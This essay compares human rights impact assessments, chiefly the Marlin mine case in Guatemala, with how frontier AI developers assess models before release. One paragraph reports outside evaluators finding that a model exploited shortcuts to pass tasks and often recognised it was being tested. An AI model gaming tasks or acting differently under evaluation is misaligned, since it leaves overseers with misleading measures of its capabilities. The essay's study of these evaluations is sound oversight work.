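# What AI pre-deployment assessments can learn from human rights impact assessments

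## Human rights impact assessments and AI assessments before release

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) studies how a project, product or policy affects, or could affect, people's internationally recognised rights, and proposes measures to prevent or repair any harm. Companies have mostly commissioned HRIAs for physical projects such as mines, oil and gas plants, and factories. An AI pre-deployment assessment is any structured study of an AI model's or system's risks done before it is released or put to use.

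Both kinds of assessment are usually completed when an organisation has already spent a lot of money and wants to go ahead, and it can often do so regardless of the findings. Mining companies, infrastructure builders and development banks have faced this problem for about two decades, and researchers have evaluated some of the results. Frontier AI developers published their first policies on testing for severe risks in 2023.

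### From environmental studies to the UN Guiding Principles

HRIA grew out of two older kinds of study. Environmental impact assessment predicts a project's effects on land, water and air, and many countries require it before they approve a large project. Social impact assessment predicts effects on livelihoods, housing and community life. Companies often combine the two in an environmental and social impact assessment (ESIA).

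Kemp and Vanclay (2013) explain in *Human rights and impact assessment* that a social impact assessor draws up a list of key issues by asking everyone concerned and adding what experience of similar projects suggests. An HRIA assessor instead begins with the full catalogue of internationally recognised rights and asks how the project could affect them. The conduct of security guards is therefore on the HRIA assessor's list even if nobody at the village meeting dares to mention it.

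Several scandals made companies care about human rights. In Nigeria, where Shell had pumped oil in Ogoniland since 1958, the military government executed the Ogoni leader Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight others in 1995 after a sham trial. Shell faced boycotts and accusations of complicity, and its share price fell. In Papua New Guinea, the mining company Barrick denied for years that guards at its Porgera mine had raped local women, until its own investigations confirmed many of the claims.

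In 2003, the United Nations considered draft norms that would have given companies the same range of human rights duties as states. Governments, companies and campaigners were divided over the draft, and the UN never adopted it. In 2005, the UN asked John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, to work on the problem. In 2011, the UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed the result, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

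The Guiding Principles rest on three pillars. States must protect people against abuses by companies, companies must respect human rights, and victims must have access to remedy, meaning whatever repairs the harm. To respect human rights, companies are to carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process with four steps: assess actual and potential harms, act on the findings, track the results, and report on them. Ruggie's version of due diligence is meant to find risks to people, unlike the ordinary kind, which a firm does before buying another firm to find hidden risks to the business. Amnesty International and others have criticised the Guiding Principles from the start for having no enforcement provisions.

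They also do not require an HRIA as such. *Guidance on Human Rights Impact Assessment of Digital Activities* (Kernell and Veiberg, 2020), written for the Danish Institute for Human Rights, treats HRIA as one of several tools a company can use for due diligence. An HRIA has a defined scope and an end date, while due diligence continues for as long as the business does. This distinction matters because most of the steps that affect people's lives come after the report.

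### The stages of an HRIA

The institute's earlier manual, *Human Rights Impact Assessment Guidance and Toolbox* (Götzmann, Bansal and colleagues, 2016), was for physical sites. It divides a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) into five phases. Before the first phase, a company screens the project to decide whether it needs an HRIA.

In the first phase, planning and scoping, the company and the assessors decide which sites, suppliers and communities to include, put together a team and write its terms of reference. Next, the team collects data and builds a baseline, a record of how people live now to measure later changes against. In the third phase, the assessors compare their findings with human rights standards and judge how severe each impact is. In the fourth phase, mitigation and management, the company should avoid a harm if it can, reduce it if it cannot, and otherwise restore what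 people lost or provide a remedy. This phase also includes monitoring and a channel for grievances. The last phase is reporting and evaluation.

Consultation is part of all five. The most important people to consult are the rights-holders, those whose own rights the project may affect, rather than the officials, charities or prominent residents who speak for them.

The food company Nestlé and the Danish Institute carried out eleven HRIAs between 2010 and 2015. A typical one took two to three months of planning, then about six weeks of data collection, including two or three weeks in the country. In those weeks the team held 70 to 80 interviews with managers, workers, community members, suppliers and outside experts. Götzmann and her co-authors advise starting as early as possible in a project and repeating the assessment at regular intervals or at important changes such as an expansion or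 closure.

What separates a sound HRIA from a poor one? Nora Götzmann, the toolbox's lead author, has proposed five criteria:

1. The assessors use international human rights standards as their yardstick, and explain why they have left out any right they do not examine.
2. They cover the full scope of harms, including those that a company contributes to or has links with through its business relationships. If soldiers guarding a mine beat protesters, the mining company cannot leave the beatings out because the soldiers work for the state. Nor can it set new jobs against ruined wells and report a net benefit.
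3. The process itself respects rights: people take part in it, nobody faces exclusion, and the participants get information they can use.
4. Someone is accountable. The assessment identifies who holds rights and who has duties, gives people in the company the responsibility and the budget to act, looks at access to remedy, and leads to a public report.
5. The company deals with harms in order of severity, and deals with all of them. Ranking settles which comes first and never which to ignore.

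Most of these criteria concern the quality of the study. Accountability bears most directly on whether anyone acts on it, and is also where a company has the most to lose. Götzmann presents the criteria as likely to make HRIAs more useful, but leaves that to be tested in further research.

### How a development bank uses an assessment

When a development bank finances a project, it reads the impact assessment before work begins, as an outsider with money at stake. In outline, the company seeking the loan commissions an environmental and social impact assessment (ESIA), and the bank's specialists compare it with the bank's own standards. The bank's board then refuses the loan or approves it, often with required actions written into the contract. The best-known standards are those of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies.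 Many commercial lenders also apply them under a voluntary agreement called the Equator Principles.

A bank has leverage over its borrower, but it still has to decide what an assessment is for. In 2004 the IFC approved a US$45 million loan for the Marlin mine in Guatemala, which the local Mayan people opposed from the beginning. In January 2005 they blockaded the access road, and one protester died when the police cleared the way for a convoy. A complaint then went to the IFC's ombudsman, an office separate from the bank's project staff. As Kemp and Vanclay recount, the ombudsman rejected the complaints about water but found that the two sides had never agreed on the purpose of consultation. The company and the IFC thought it enough to tell people about the project, describe some of its impacts and ask for ideas on related development work. Many local leaders believed they had the right to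 decide whether the mine should operate on their territory. On the company and the IFC's view, a community's refusal is information to record, and the loan can still go ahead.

### Two families of AI assessment

AI assessments before release come in two families, which differ in what they examine and in who carries them out.

The first is the testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers follow published policies, called safety frameworks, that set out which risks they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a stated threshold. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, the process usually has two stages, and the company's own staff carry out both. They first test whether the model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to give substantial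 help to someone making a biological weapon. If it does, they add safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer reports the tests and safeguards in a system card published with the model.

Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer, can rerun the developer's tests, attack its safeguards with their own methods, or supply expertise it lacks. The Forum describes their work as a complement to internal testing, never a replacement. In August 2025 the Forum also acknowledged that few organisations could do this work and that technical standards for it did not yet exist.

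The decision to release stays inside the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the outcome. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend release, further evaluation, or stronger protections.

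Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a similar arrangement. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026, staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, separately from the system cards, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how development and release should proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in the company's governance, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve a report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks.

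Anthropic must get a full external review only if a model is "highly capable", which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls a very high bar, and the company has also cut important information from the public report. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to ask for a review in other cases, and Anthropic needs the trust's consent to the choice of reviewers. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

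Customers, outside researchers, journalists and the companies' own employees read these documents, and now regulators do too. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which relates its practices to a California transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The second family of assessments examines a particular use of an AI system. Kernell and Veiberg list examples that may call for an HRIA: a recruitment firm that wants software to analyse candidates' speech, a bank that scores credit risk by combining its own records with data it has bought, and a public body that commissions an algorithm to identify vulnerable groups for its social security programmes. The assessor is the organisation that builds, buys or uses the system, or a consultant it pays.

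The most familiar legal form is the data protection impact assessment, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires before high-risk processing of personal data. The organisation in charge of the data describes the planned processing, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to people and sets out countermeasures. It has to ask the people concerned for their views only "where appropriate", and it need not publish the result, so the main reader may well be the organisation itself. The organisation also decides whether to proceed, but it must first consult the data protection authority if it cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Article 27 of the EU AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for certain users of high-risk AI systems.

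The same model can go through both kinds of assessment. For example, a developer might test whether it helps users with weapons, and a year later a welfare office might assess how it will affect claimants. Both assessments can miss many harms. Anthropic confines its policy to catastrophic risks and deals with other harms through its rules for users and its research on social effects. Such a framework is narrow by design when judged by Götzmann's second criterion, the full scope of harms. The welfare office sees harms that the framework leaves out, but only those that arise from its own use of the model, and it seldom has the means to examine the model itself.

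### Telling an assessment from paperwork

Kemp and Vanclay expect that a company's respect for rights will be measured by its ability to link assessment to decisions and actions. Kernell and Veiberg warn that staff may instead come to see human rights as a "box ticking exercise" and regard the work as done once the report is finished. Compliance paperwork is an assessment of this kind, which meets a formal requirement but has findings that could not have changed the decision or the project.

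A simple way to check whether an assessment can affect a decision is to ask, preferably before it starts, what finding would change the decision and who would be bound to act on that finding. If nobody can answer both questions, the assessment is paperwork, however good the fieldwork. An assessment that changes nothing can still pass this test, since some projects deserve to go ahead as planned.

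The check only works if one specifies the decision at stake. In September 2015 the telecommunications company Telia announced plans to sell its subsidiaries in six Eurasian countries. Consultants carried out HRIAs of the sale for Telia between October 2015 and May 2016. By then the findings could hardly have changed whether Telia left, but they could still have changed how it left. Google commissioned an assessment earlier in the process, to inform the development of a tool for recognising celebrities in film and television footage, so a bad finding could in principle have led to a different design.

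OpenAI provides the clearest pass so far among frontier developers. Its framework sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards at that level even during development. In early August 2026, after a few days of internal tests on Astra, an unreleased model, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and announced the pause in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on September 1.

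In this case the company had specified the finding years in advance, and it gave something up as a result. The example is limited, though, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and made the decision, and nobody outside the company could have made it stop. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI had also paused its largest planned training run of one kind and was preparing a new version of the framework. That pause is weaker evidence for the value of assessment, because an accident contributed to it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the Astra results and a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

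Anthropic's policy is clearer about who is responsible, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, than about what finding would require them to delay a model. Earlier versions committed the company to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to the latter alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. That may be right, but it means a Risk Report can describe a serious risk and still conclude that the company should proceed. Anthropic still makes a firm commitment to delay in one case, when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last as long as Anthropic needs to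 make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

The data protection assessment does fairly well by comparison. It is weak on consultation and public disclosure, but the law specifies what must happen when an organisation identifies a high risk that it cannot reduce.

### Where the comparison is weak

Guidance on HRIA took large physical projects, such as mines, as its model, and its methods assume that an assessor can travel to the site and talk to the people around it. A general-purpose AI model has users almost everywhere, and it can also harm people who have never used it. Facebook's 2018 assessment of its platform in Sri Lanka covered only one product in one country, yet the assessors spent about two weeks there, interviewed around thirty civil society organisations and other experts, and held focus groups with users. Kernell and Veiberg propose limiting an HRIA to a particular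 product, place and stage of the product's life, and choosing the cases where the harm could be worst.

Lessons about consultation therefore apply well to assessments of a particular use, where the assessor can identify the people affected. A welfare office, for example, has its claimants' addresses. The lessons are harder to apply to a general model before release, because its developer would have to choose a few groups out of billions of people and defend that choice.

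Assessments of AI models can also go out of date faster than assessments of mines. Reviewing an ESIA's findings every three to five years counts as good practice, but a developer may replace a model several times in that period. Even an unchanged model can do more when someone gives it better tools or more computing power. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British government test of hacking ability in which a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest amount tested. An assessment therefore describes a model together with its tools and computing power, and it goes out of date when any of these changes.

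Kernell and Veiberg recommend reassessing a digital product whenever its scale, scope or use shifts, and AI assessments should borrow this practice from human rights impact assessments. It is more useful than reassessing on a fixed schedule. Developers can withdraw or alter a model on their own servers within hours, whereas a mining company cannot move a tailings dam. Monitoring after release can therefore achieve more for AI than for mining, except where the developer has published the model for anyone to download.

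The hardest difference to bridge is the kind of harm. Most HRIAs of business projects have examined operations already under way, and their best evidence comes from people who have lost land or water or suffered violence. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic designed with an AI model, so there are no witnesses to interview about that risk. Everyone is a potential victim, so no particular group has an obvious claim to take part in the assessment.

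Developers rely on capability tests instead, which can mislead in ways that a water sample does not. OpenAI's playbook gives two examples from outside evaluators. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the figure to about 6 after discarding successes in which the model had exploited shortcuts. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform. It did not, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed signs that it had recognised it was being tested. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI acknowledges that structured safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

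HRIA offers little guidance on how to measure a risk of this kind. Its experience of who commissions a study, who may see it and who has to answer it still applies, because these questions do not depend on whether the harm has already happened. AI assessors can also adopt the Guiding Principles' practice of ranking harms by severity before considering their likelihood, so that a catastrophe is not excluded merely because it is improbable.

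## What evaluations of mining assessments found

Few people have studied whether HRIAs change what companies do. In 2017 Nora Götzmann knew of no systematic study of whether HRIAs of individual projects work. Later writing has not provided one. OpenGlobalRights' *How can human rights impact assessments contribute to responsible business conduct?*, which draws on a handbook of current practice, describes wide differences in how assessors work, which standards they apply and how much they achieve. Companies mostly commission HRIAs voluntarily, and whether they act on the findings often depends on their goodwill.

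The evidence consists mainly of histories of single cases and a recent review of published mining assessments. The Marlin gold mine in Guatemala is unusually well documented, partly because the assessors wrote at length about what went wrong with their own study.

### What published mining assessments contain

In *Bridging the Gap Between HRIA and Real Impact*, Christopher (2026), a consultant at the British firm Synergy Global Consulting, reviewed publicly available HRIAs of mining projects from 2012 to 2025. The projects ranged from mines awaiting approval to mines in operation. Christopher asked whether the assessors had identified harms clearly, specified actions and named the people responsible, whether anyone measured the results, and whether the public could see the findings and the company's response.

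The source is a conference slide deck, and Christopher does not say how many HRIAs the review covered or how many had each weakness. The words "most", "often" and "rarely" are Christopher's and cannot be converted into percentages.

Christopher found that assessors who spoke directly with rights-holders explained more fully how the company's activities led to particular harms, while those who relied on representatives tended to describe harms in general terms. For example, a village leader might say that dust is a problem, while a woman who lives beside the haul road can add when the trucks pass and what she can no longer dry outdoors. Christopher argues that companies are more likely to act when they know which activity harms whom. This is plausible, but a review of documents cannot establish it, because a company that lets assessors talk freely to villagers may also be more willing to act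 on what it learns.

Most of the HRIAs covered both harms that had happened and harms that might happen, but they tended not to distinguish them clearly. Assessors wrote that a mine "could cause" or "may contribute" to a harm even when they were discussing the present. The distinction matters because companies should remedy past harms and prevent possible ones. If a well has already run dry, a company that reads only that the mine "may affect" access to water can respond with a monitoring programme without replacing the well. Assessors sometimes use cautious wording because they cannot tell whether a harm has occurred, but they should then say so.

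The assessors also paid little attention to the company's existing systems for preventing and repairing harm, or to whether anyone checked that those systems worked, so a company can keep using a measure that has already failed.

The recommendations were often generic. Christopher's examples include "develop policy", "update plan", "continue", "engage" and "train". The assessors rarely made a particular department or manager responsible for a recommendation. Of all the weaknesses the review found, generic recommendations contribute most to turning an assessment into paperwork. A company can hardly fail to "continue" or "engage", so nobody can later show that it ignored the advice.

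Finally, Christopher found little public evidence of what companies did about the harms or whether their response was adequate. Christopher opens the review by asking whether HRIAs lead to real change on the ground, but no one can answer that from published HRIAs when companies do not publish what they did next. The review is therefore good evidence of how assessors write, but much weaker on what their work achieves.

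### How the Marlin assessment began

Marlin produced gold and silver from 2005 to 2017. Two Mayan peoples live around it, the Mam in the municipality of San Miguel Ixtahuacán and the Sipakapense in Sipacapa. In June 2005, five months after the fatal clash over the road blockade, Sipacapa voted almost unanimously to reject the mine. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2007 that the result was not binding, according to *Goldcorp Inc.'s Marlin mine*, a case study by the Canadian Network on Corporate Accountability (CNCA), a coalition of civil society groups. By then the mine belonged to the Canadian company Goldcorp, which had merged with the previous owner, Glamis Gold, in late 2006.

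Shareholders pressed Goldcorp for a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) of its mine in Guatemala. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investors spur Goldcorp to address human rights in Guatemala* lists a Canadian union's staff pension fund, the Ethical Funds Company and two Swedish national pension funds. According to Fair Jewelry Action's *Investors Spur Gold Corp To Address CSR In Guatemala*, investors had been talking to the company for more than two years when they visited the mine in February 2008 and then submitted a shareholder resolution. In March, Goldcorp signed an agreement with them to commission and pay for an HRIA. The shareholders expected it to take 8 to 12 months, but the final report appeared more than two years later.

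On Common Ground Consultants' *Human Rights Assessment of Goldcorp's Marlin Mine* (2010) sets out the terms of the agreement. A steering committee directed the work, with one member each from Goldcorp, the shareholder group and Guatemalan civil society. The committee set the scope and timetable and chose both the consultants, On Common Ground of Vancouver, and a peer reviewer, the London organisation International Alert.

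Goldcorp paid for the assessment, but neither it nor its Guatemalan subsidiary, Montana, could edit the report or had any say over its findings. The committee could classify factual information as confidential, and did so for one item. At the start, the parties amended the agreement to make clear that the purpose was to improve the company's respect for human rights, not its ability to operate profitably in Guatemala. Goldcorp also committed to publishing a response and a detailed action plan.

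These terms gave the assessors considerable protection from the company paying them, but gave less to the people living around the mine, who had no reserved seat on the committee. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Goldcorp Inc's Pre-determined Human Rights Impact Assessment to proceed in Guatemala* contains a statement critics issued after the consultants accepted the contract. The critics objected that nobody had consulted the communities about the study and that Goldcorp would keep mining during it. They predicted that the consultants' work would "legitimize" the mine.

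### Fieldwork during a conflict

The assessors had planned for local organisations or community representatives to help design and oversee the study. They spent more than 80 days in the two municipalities, including an unbroken stay from mid-January to the end of March 2009, and used much of that time trying to arrange this participation.

Meanwhile a national debate about the mining law grew more heated, and people began to treat the assessment as a proxy for the whole dispute over mining. The assessors asked community authorities to decide whether and how to take part, but meetings about this increasingly ended in conflict and threats of violence. On Common Ground Consultants concluded that the assessment was adding to the tension and might put participants at risk.

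In May 2009 the steering committee agreed to a narrower study, based on the company's policies and practices, existing data, and as many interviews as the assessors could get. Some local leaders in San Miguel were willing to find people with different views and invite them to talk, but the assessors had no such help in Sipacapa.

Between November 2008 and June 2009 they held 189 individual interviews, nine group interviews with 84 people, 10 focus groups with 95 people and eight informal discussions. They also reviewed over 700 documents. Every participant asked for anonymity.

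These are large numbers for an HRIA, with more than twice as many individual interviews as in a typical Nestlé assessment. But the people most likely to object to the mine were largely missing. Only 35 of the 213 local participants lived in Sipacapa, and about ten of those worked at the mine. The organisations most opposed to it turned down the assessors' invitations, and some encouraged others to do the same.

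The assessors also published a breakdown of participants by main category. It includes 90 local people who worked or had worked at the mine, 25 contractors, and 29 people who took part in or worked for the programmes of the company's foundation. Another nine were land sellers or members of relocated families. The breakdown doesn't show overlap between categories, so a worker who had also sold land appears only as a worker. Still, many interviewees had received wages or other benefits from the company.

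Only a small percentage of the nearly 350 people whom the assessors met proposed closing the mine. That low figure is weak evidence of local opinion, because the groups campaigning for closure had stayed away, and it contrasts sharply with the vote in Sipacapa four years earlier. The concerns that came up often despite the opponents' absence are more informative. Conflict was the most common, at 53%, and water quality was at 39%.

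The lack of participation also ended the plan for peer review. The steering committee, after consulting International Alert, decided that the review was no longer possible, which the assessors attribute to the revised scope. That is a weak reason to drop all outside review. A reviewer could still have checked whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, and a study with large gaps needs that check more than a complete one.

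The assessors and the committee also changed the study's name from "human rights impact assessment" to "human rights assessment", recognising that a full impact assessment would require more work and wider participation. The new name was more accurate and signalled to readers that the report was not a full measurement of the mine's effects on people.

### What the assessors could establish

Nobody had done a baseline study of human rights or the relevant social conditions before the mine opened, and the company had not monitored them well since. For many allegations, the assessors could not determine whether the mine had caused the harm.

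They dealt with this by examining the company's conduct as well as its effects. If an action by Goldcorp or Montana had demonstrably worsened people's situation, they called it an "infringement". If inaction by the company had created the potential for harm, they called it a "failure to respect", which did not require proof that anyone had suffered. They then compared each allegation with the company's policies and records. An allegation was more credible if the company had no adequate procedure for preventing that kind of harm.

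Judging a company by its procedures is sensible when harm cannot be proved, and it resembles how frontier AI developers judge their safeguards. But a missing procedure is only indirect evidence of harm, since a badly run company may have harmed nobody and one with good paperwork may be hiding serious abuses.

The checklist used in the assessment worked less well. The steering committee had chosen an online one from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, and the assessors found 243 of its questions relevant to Marlin. They marked a question red only if every indicator under it was red, and green only if every indicator was green, so 217 of the 243 questions came out yellow. Ratings this uniform give a manager almost no idea what to fix first. The public could not see the detailed results, because the checklist was proprietary.

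The written findings were more useful. The Canadian Press article *Independent report criticizes Goldcorp's human rights record in Guatemala* (Owram, 2010) reported that Goldcorp and the Guatemalan government had not done enough to get indigenous communities' approval before construction. The assessors urged the company to halt all land acquisition, exploration and expansion until it had properly consulted the communities and agreed with them on how any future land purchases would work.

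CNCA also quotes their finding of a "systemic failure to address grievances in the communities". They were less critical about water. According to CNCA's (2021) timeline, they thought the company had apparently dealt with earlier problems of water quality and erosion, and they attributed some poor test results to the region's water in general. But they thought the plan for closing the mine was weak.

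*2008-2017 Goldcorp Human Rights Impact Assessment*, a summary from the University of London project Legal Cultures of the Subsoil, lists four general recommendations for the company: adopt a comprehensive human rights policy; carry out further impact assessments and fill information gaps; establish respect for human rights at every level of management; and strengthen its monitoring, auditing and reporting.

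The call for a halt was more specific than the recommendations that Christopher describes, so anyone could later check whether Goldcorp had bought land or expanded the mine. But the assessors thought Sipacapa's absence most weakened their findings on prior consultation and land acquisition, the two subjects of that recommendation. They had also written most of the recommendations without being able to consult the affected people, and they advised Goldcorp to consult them before going ahead with anything that was not urgent.

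### The mine stays open

The assessors' report came out on 17 May 2010. Three days later the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, a body of the Organization of American States, asked Guatemala to suspend the mine. The commission was responding to a 2007 petition from Mayan communities rather than to the report. According to Legal Cultures of the Subsoil's *2007 IACHR petition and precautionary measures regarding Marlin Mine authorization*, the petitioners complained that the government had authorised the mine without properly consulting them and had then ignored their vote.

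Accounts of the government's answer differ. According to CIEL and MiningWatch Canada's *Guatemala defies human rights body, refuses to suspend Marlin mine* (2011), President Álvaro Colom promised in June 2010 to carry out the commission's measures, but his government went back on this a year later. Goldcorp's web page about the mine, *Marlin*, says the government promised only to start the legal process for deciding whether a suspension was justified. Newmont (2019), which bought Goldcorp, describes that process as extensive and says several agencies took part.

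In July 2011 the energy and mines ministry decided it had no cause to suspend the mine. CNCA objects that the government relied on a review of 23 studies that it never made public. Goldcorp answers that independent analyses of quarterly water samples, collected by the company and a community monitoring committee, supported the decision.

The commission withdrew its request for an emergency suspension in December 2011, but that decision was not a finding that the mine had caused no harm. Goldcorp's chief executive, Chuck Jeannes, took it as recognition of evidence that the mine had never harmed health or the environment (quoted in Intercontinental Cry's *Inter-American Commission on Human Rights Gives in to Pressure From Guatemala*). Rights Action (2012) pointed out that the commission still required Guatemala to ensure suitable water for the communities and had not yet decided the complaint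 about consent.

The mine operated until it closed in 2017.

### What Goldcorp did with the recommendations

Goldcorp published its first response to the assessment in June 2010 and updates in October 2010, April 2011 and June 2017. In a reply to a critic, Goldcorp (2012) called itself "diligent" in implementing the recommendations. Goldcorp's *2017 Sustainability Report* describes the human rights policy, training and complaints channels it had by then. CNCA's account is much less favourable. The table compares some of the main recommendations with what followed.

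| What the assessors recommended | What followed | Source for what followed |
|---|---|---|
| A comprehensive human rights policy | Goldcorp released a policy in 2011 and revised it in 2015 | Goldcorp |
| Respect for human rights at every level of management | Goldcorp launched a management system in 2014 that included human rights | Goldcorp |
| Stronger monitoring, auditing and reporting | Goldcorp published two updates within a year, and a third six years later | Goldcorp |
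| No land acquisition, exploration or expansion before proper consultation | Goldcorp did not carry out the halt | CNCA |
| Agreements with communities about future land purchases | Goldcorp had no formal overarching agreement with the Mam or the Sipakapense in 2017 | Goldcorp |

Goldcorp also says that it put operational changes at Marlin, including new exploration areas, through a formal engagement process, and that community leaders signed records of the results. That is some form of consultation, but the assessors had asked for a halt until the company had consulted properly. Goldcorp's other mines and projects in or near indigenous territories were all in Canada, and it reported formal agreements with every group it listed there.

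On this evidence, Goldcorp adopted the recommendations that head office could carry out by writing policies and changing procedures, but not the one that would have restricted the mine. The agreement with the shareholders required the company to respond in public but set no penalty for refusing a recommendation, so Goldcorp could keep all its promises about the process and still expand.

The best-known figure on the aftermath is that Goldcorp had completed only 24 of 42 recommendations when the mine closed. CNCA attributes the count to civil society groups, citing a 2019 article by Jackie McVicar published by the campaign United for Mining Justice, and states that it did not independently verify the allegations in the reports it cites. The count is therefore best read as an allegation by the mine's critics.

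CNCA describes the 42 as recommendations "for mine closure", which is probably loose wording. Closure takes up about three of the assessment's more than 200 pages, so the number more likely covers a wider set of commitments reviewed when the mine closed. The natural place to check is *Marlin Mine at Closure*, a review of Goldcorp's commitments that the consultancy BSR completed in June 2017. Goldcorp gives no total on its web page, and claims only that it adopted all the recommendations about communicating its progress.

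Even an accurate count would be a poor measure of success, because it gives writing a policy the same weight as halting land purchases. A company could complete 24 easy items and skip the few that would make the most difference to people living beside the mine.

The dispute over closure illustrates the problem. The assessors warned in 2010 that the closure plan was weak. Two years later, according to CNCA, shareholders were still asking Goldcorp to raise its water cleanup budget from US$2 million to US$30 million. Goldcorp says it spent more than US$130 million on regional infrastructure over the life of the mine, including clean water for communities. CNCA, citing a local group, reports that ten springs have disappeared, and adds that some residents still have no drinkable water. These claims can all be true, since a company can spend a great deal on infrastructure without restoring a particular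 spring.

### Did the assessment legitimise the mine?

In an academic paper, *Mining, human rights and the socially responsible investment industry*, Catherine Coumans (2012) later defended the critics' 2008 prediction. She argues that Goldcorp's relationship with the investors led to a flawed process that protected the company and made it harder for the communities to defend their own interests. Coumans is not a neutral judge, because she works for MiningWatch Canada, which campaigned against the mine. But her argument deserves a serious answer, because it implies that a poor assessment can be worse than none.

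Some of the evidence supports her. Goldcorp received credit for the assessment before the work began. When the company agreed to it in 2008, a representative of one of the pension funds, quoted by Fair Jewelry Action, said that Goldcorp was "behaving responsibly" and deserved praise. Four years later, Goldcorp answered criticism of the mine by encouraging readers to consult the assessment, using a report that criticised the company as evidence of its openness.

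The design also left out the central dispute. The assessors were to determine how the mine affected human rights and how the company could do better, which took the mine's existence for granted. People in Sipacapa had voted on whether the mine should operate at all. The IFC's ombudsman had found this same disagreement about the purpose of consultation in 2005. People who believe that the community has a right to refuse may feel that they give up that right by helping a study that can only recommend improvements. The mine's opponents reasonably stayed away, but their absence made the report less representative.

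The usual reply is that the assessors documented failures that nobody else could have, because no other investigator had comparable access to managers, staff and internal records. For example, Goldcorp's opponents, who wanted the mine to close, filed a complaint in 2009 with Canada's National Contact Point, a government office that handles complaints about Canadian companies abroad (National Contact Point 2011). According to CNCA, the opponents wanted an investigation but the office offered to arrange a dialogue, and none of the international complaints before May 2010 led to an independent investigation.

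Access to the company let the assessors find things that outsiders could not have. When they asked for records of how the company had handled particular incidents and complaints, it often had none. In some cases they suspected that it had no basis for its claims. An outside researcher who received no documents would not have known whether the company was withholding them or had none.

The reply is less convincing about consultation. The communities had been saying since at least 2005 that nobody had properly consulted them, and the Inter-American Commission already had their petition a year before the assessors started. The assessors mainly confirmed what the communities had said. This was still useful because Goldcorp had paid for the report and could not easily dismiss it as the work of outsiders. CNCA now uses the report's findings and recommendations against the company.

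There is also little sign that the assessment kept the mine open, since Guatemala based its decision on its own review. The assessment did not block the communities' petition either. The commission asked for a suspension three days after the assessors' report appeared. This counts against Coumans's claim that the process weakened the communities, at least before the commission. In the villages, however, the assessors themselves found that their presence was making the conflict worse, which supports her claim.

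The objection is therefore stronger against the agreement that created the study than against the report. Goldcorp gained a reputation for responsibility by promising to answer the findings, and kept mining in the meantime. The shareholders could have asked for more, such as a freeze on land purchases and expansion until the company had responded to the report, so that it had to give something up before it received the credit. The communities could also have carried out their own assessment, which would at least have let them choose the question.

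### Why the effect is hard to measure

Nobody knows how typical Marlin is, because companies keep most HRIAs to themselves. *What direction for human rights impact assessments?* (2013), written by two consultants, says that companies conduct much of their human rights due diligence under legal privilege, which protects communications with lawyers from disclosure. It calls Marlin "a rare exception". The consultants had examined the internal standards of six global mining companies, and all six required their operations to assess human rights risks and impacts, so many more assessments must exist than the public has seen. The paper itself draws on five projects for one mining company and describes the consultants' method without naming the client or giving the results.

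The published cases are a biased sample, and the bias could run in either direction. A company may publish an HRIA because it is proud of its record, because it expects mild findings, or because a scandal has left it little choice. Marlin is an example of the last reason. Goldcorp had agreed to openness under pressure from shareholders, and the mine was already notorious, so we would expect worse findings there than at an average mine.

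Publication can also affect what assessors write. A company's lawyers have reason to prefer "may contribute" to "caused" in a document that a claimant could use in court, and this may explain some of the vagueness that Christopher found. A confidential version, or a separate internal plan, might name the managers responsible and give them deadlines. If so, published HRIAs make the work behind them look more like paperwork than it is. But unpublished assessments could equally be worse, because no public criticism pushes the company to improve them.

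Even with access to every HRIA, evaluators would face the harder problem of working out what would have happened without the assessment. Goldcorp released a human rights policy a year after the assessors recommended one. But during the study, Goldcorp had joined the International Council on Mining and Metals, an industry association that was promoting human rights standards. The UN endorsed the Guiding Principles in 2011, the same year Goldcorp released its policy, and other large mining companies were adopting similar rules. Shareholders were also pressing for change and might have obtained a policy without any fieldwork. The assessment may have caused the policy, brought it forward by a year or two, or made no difference.

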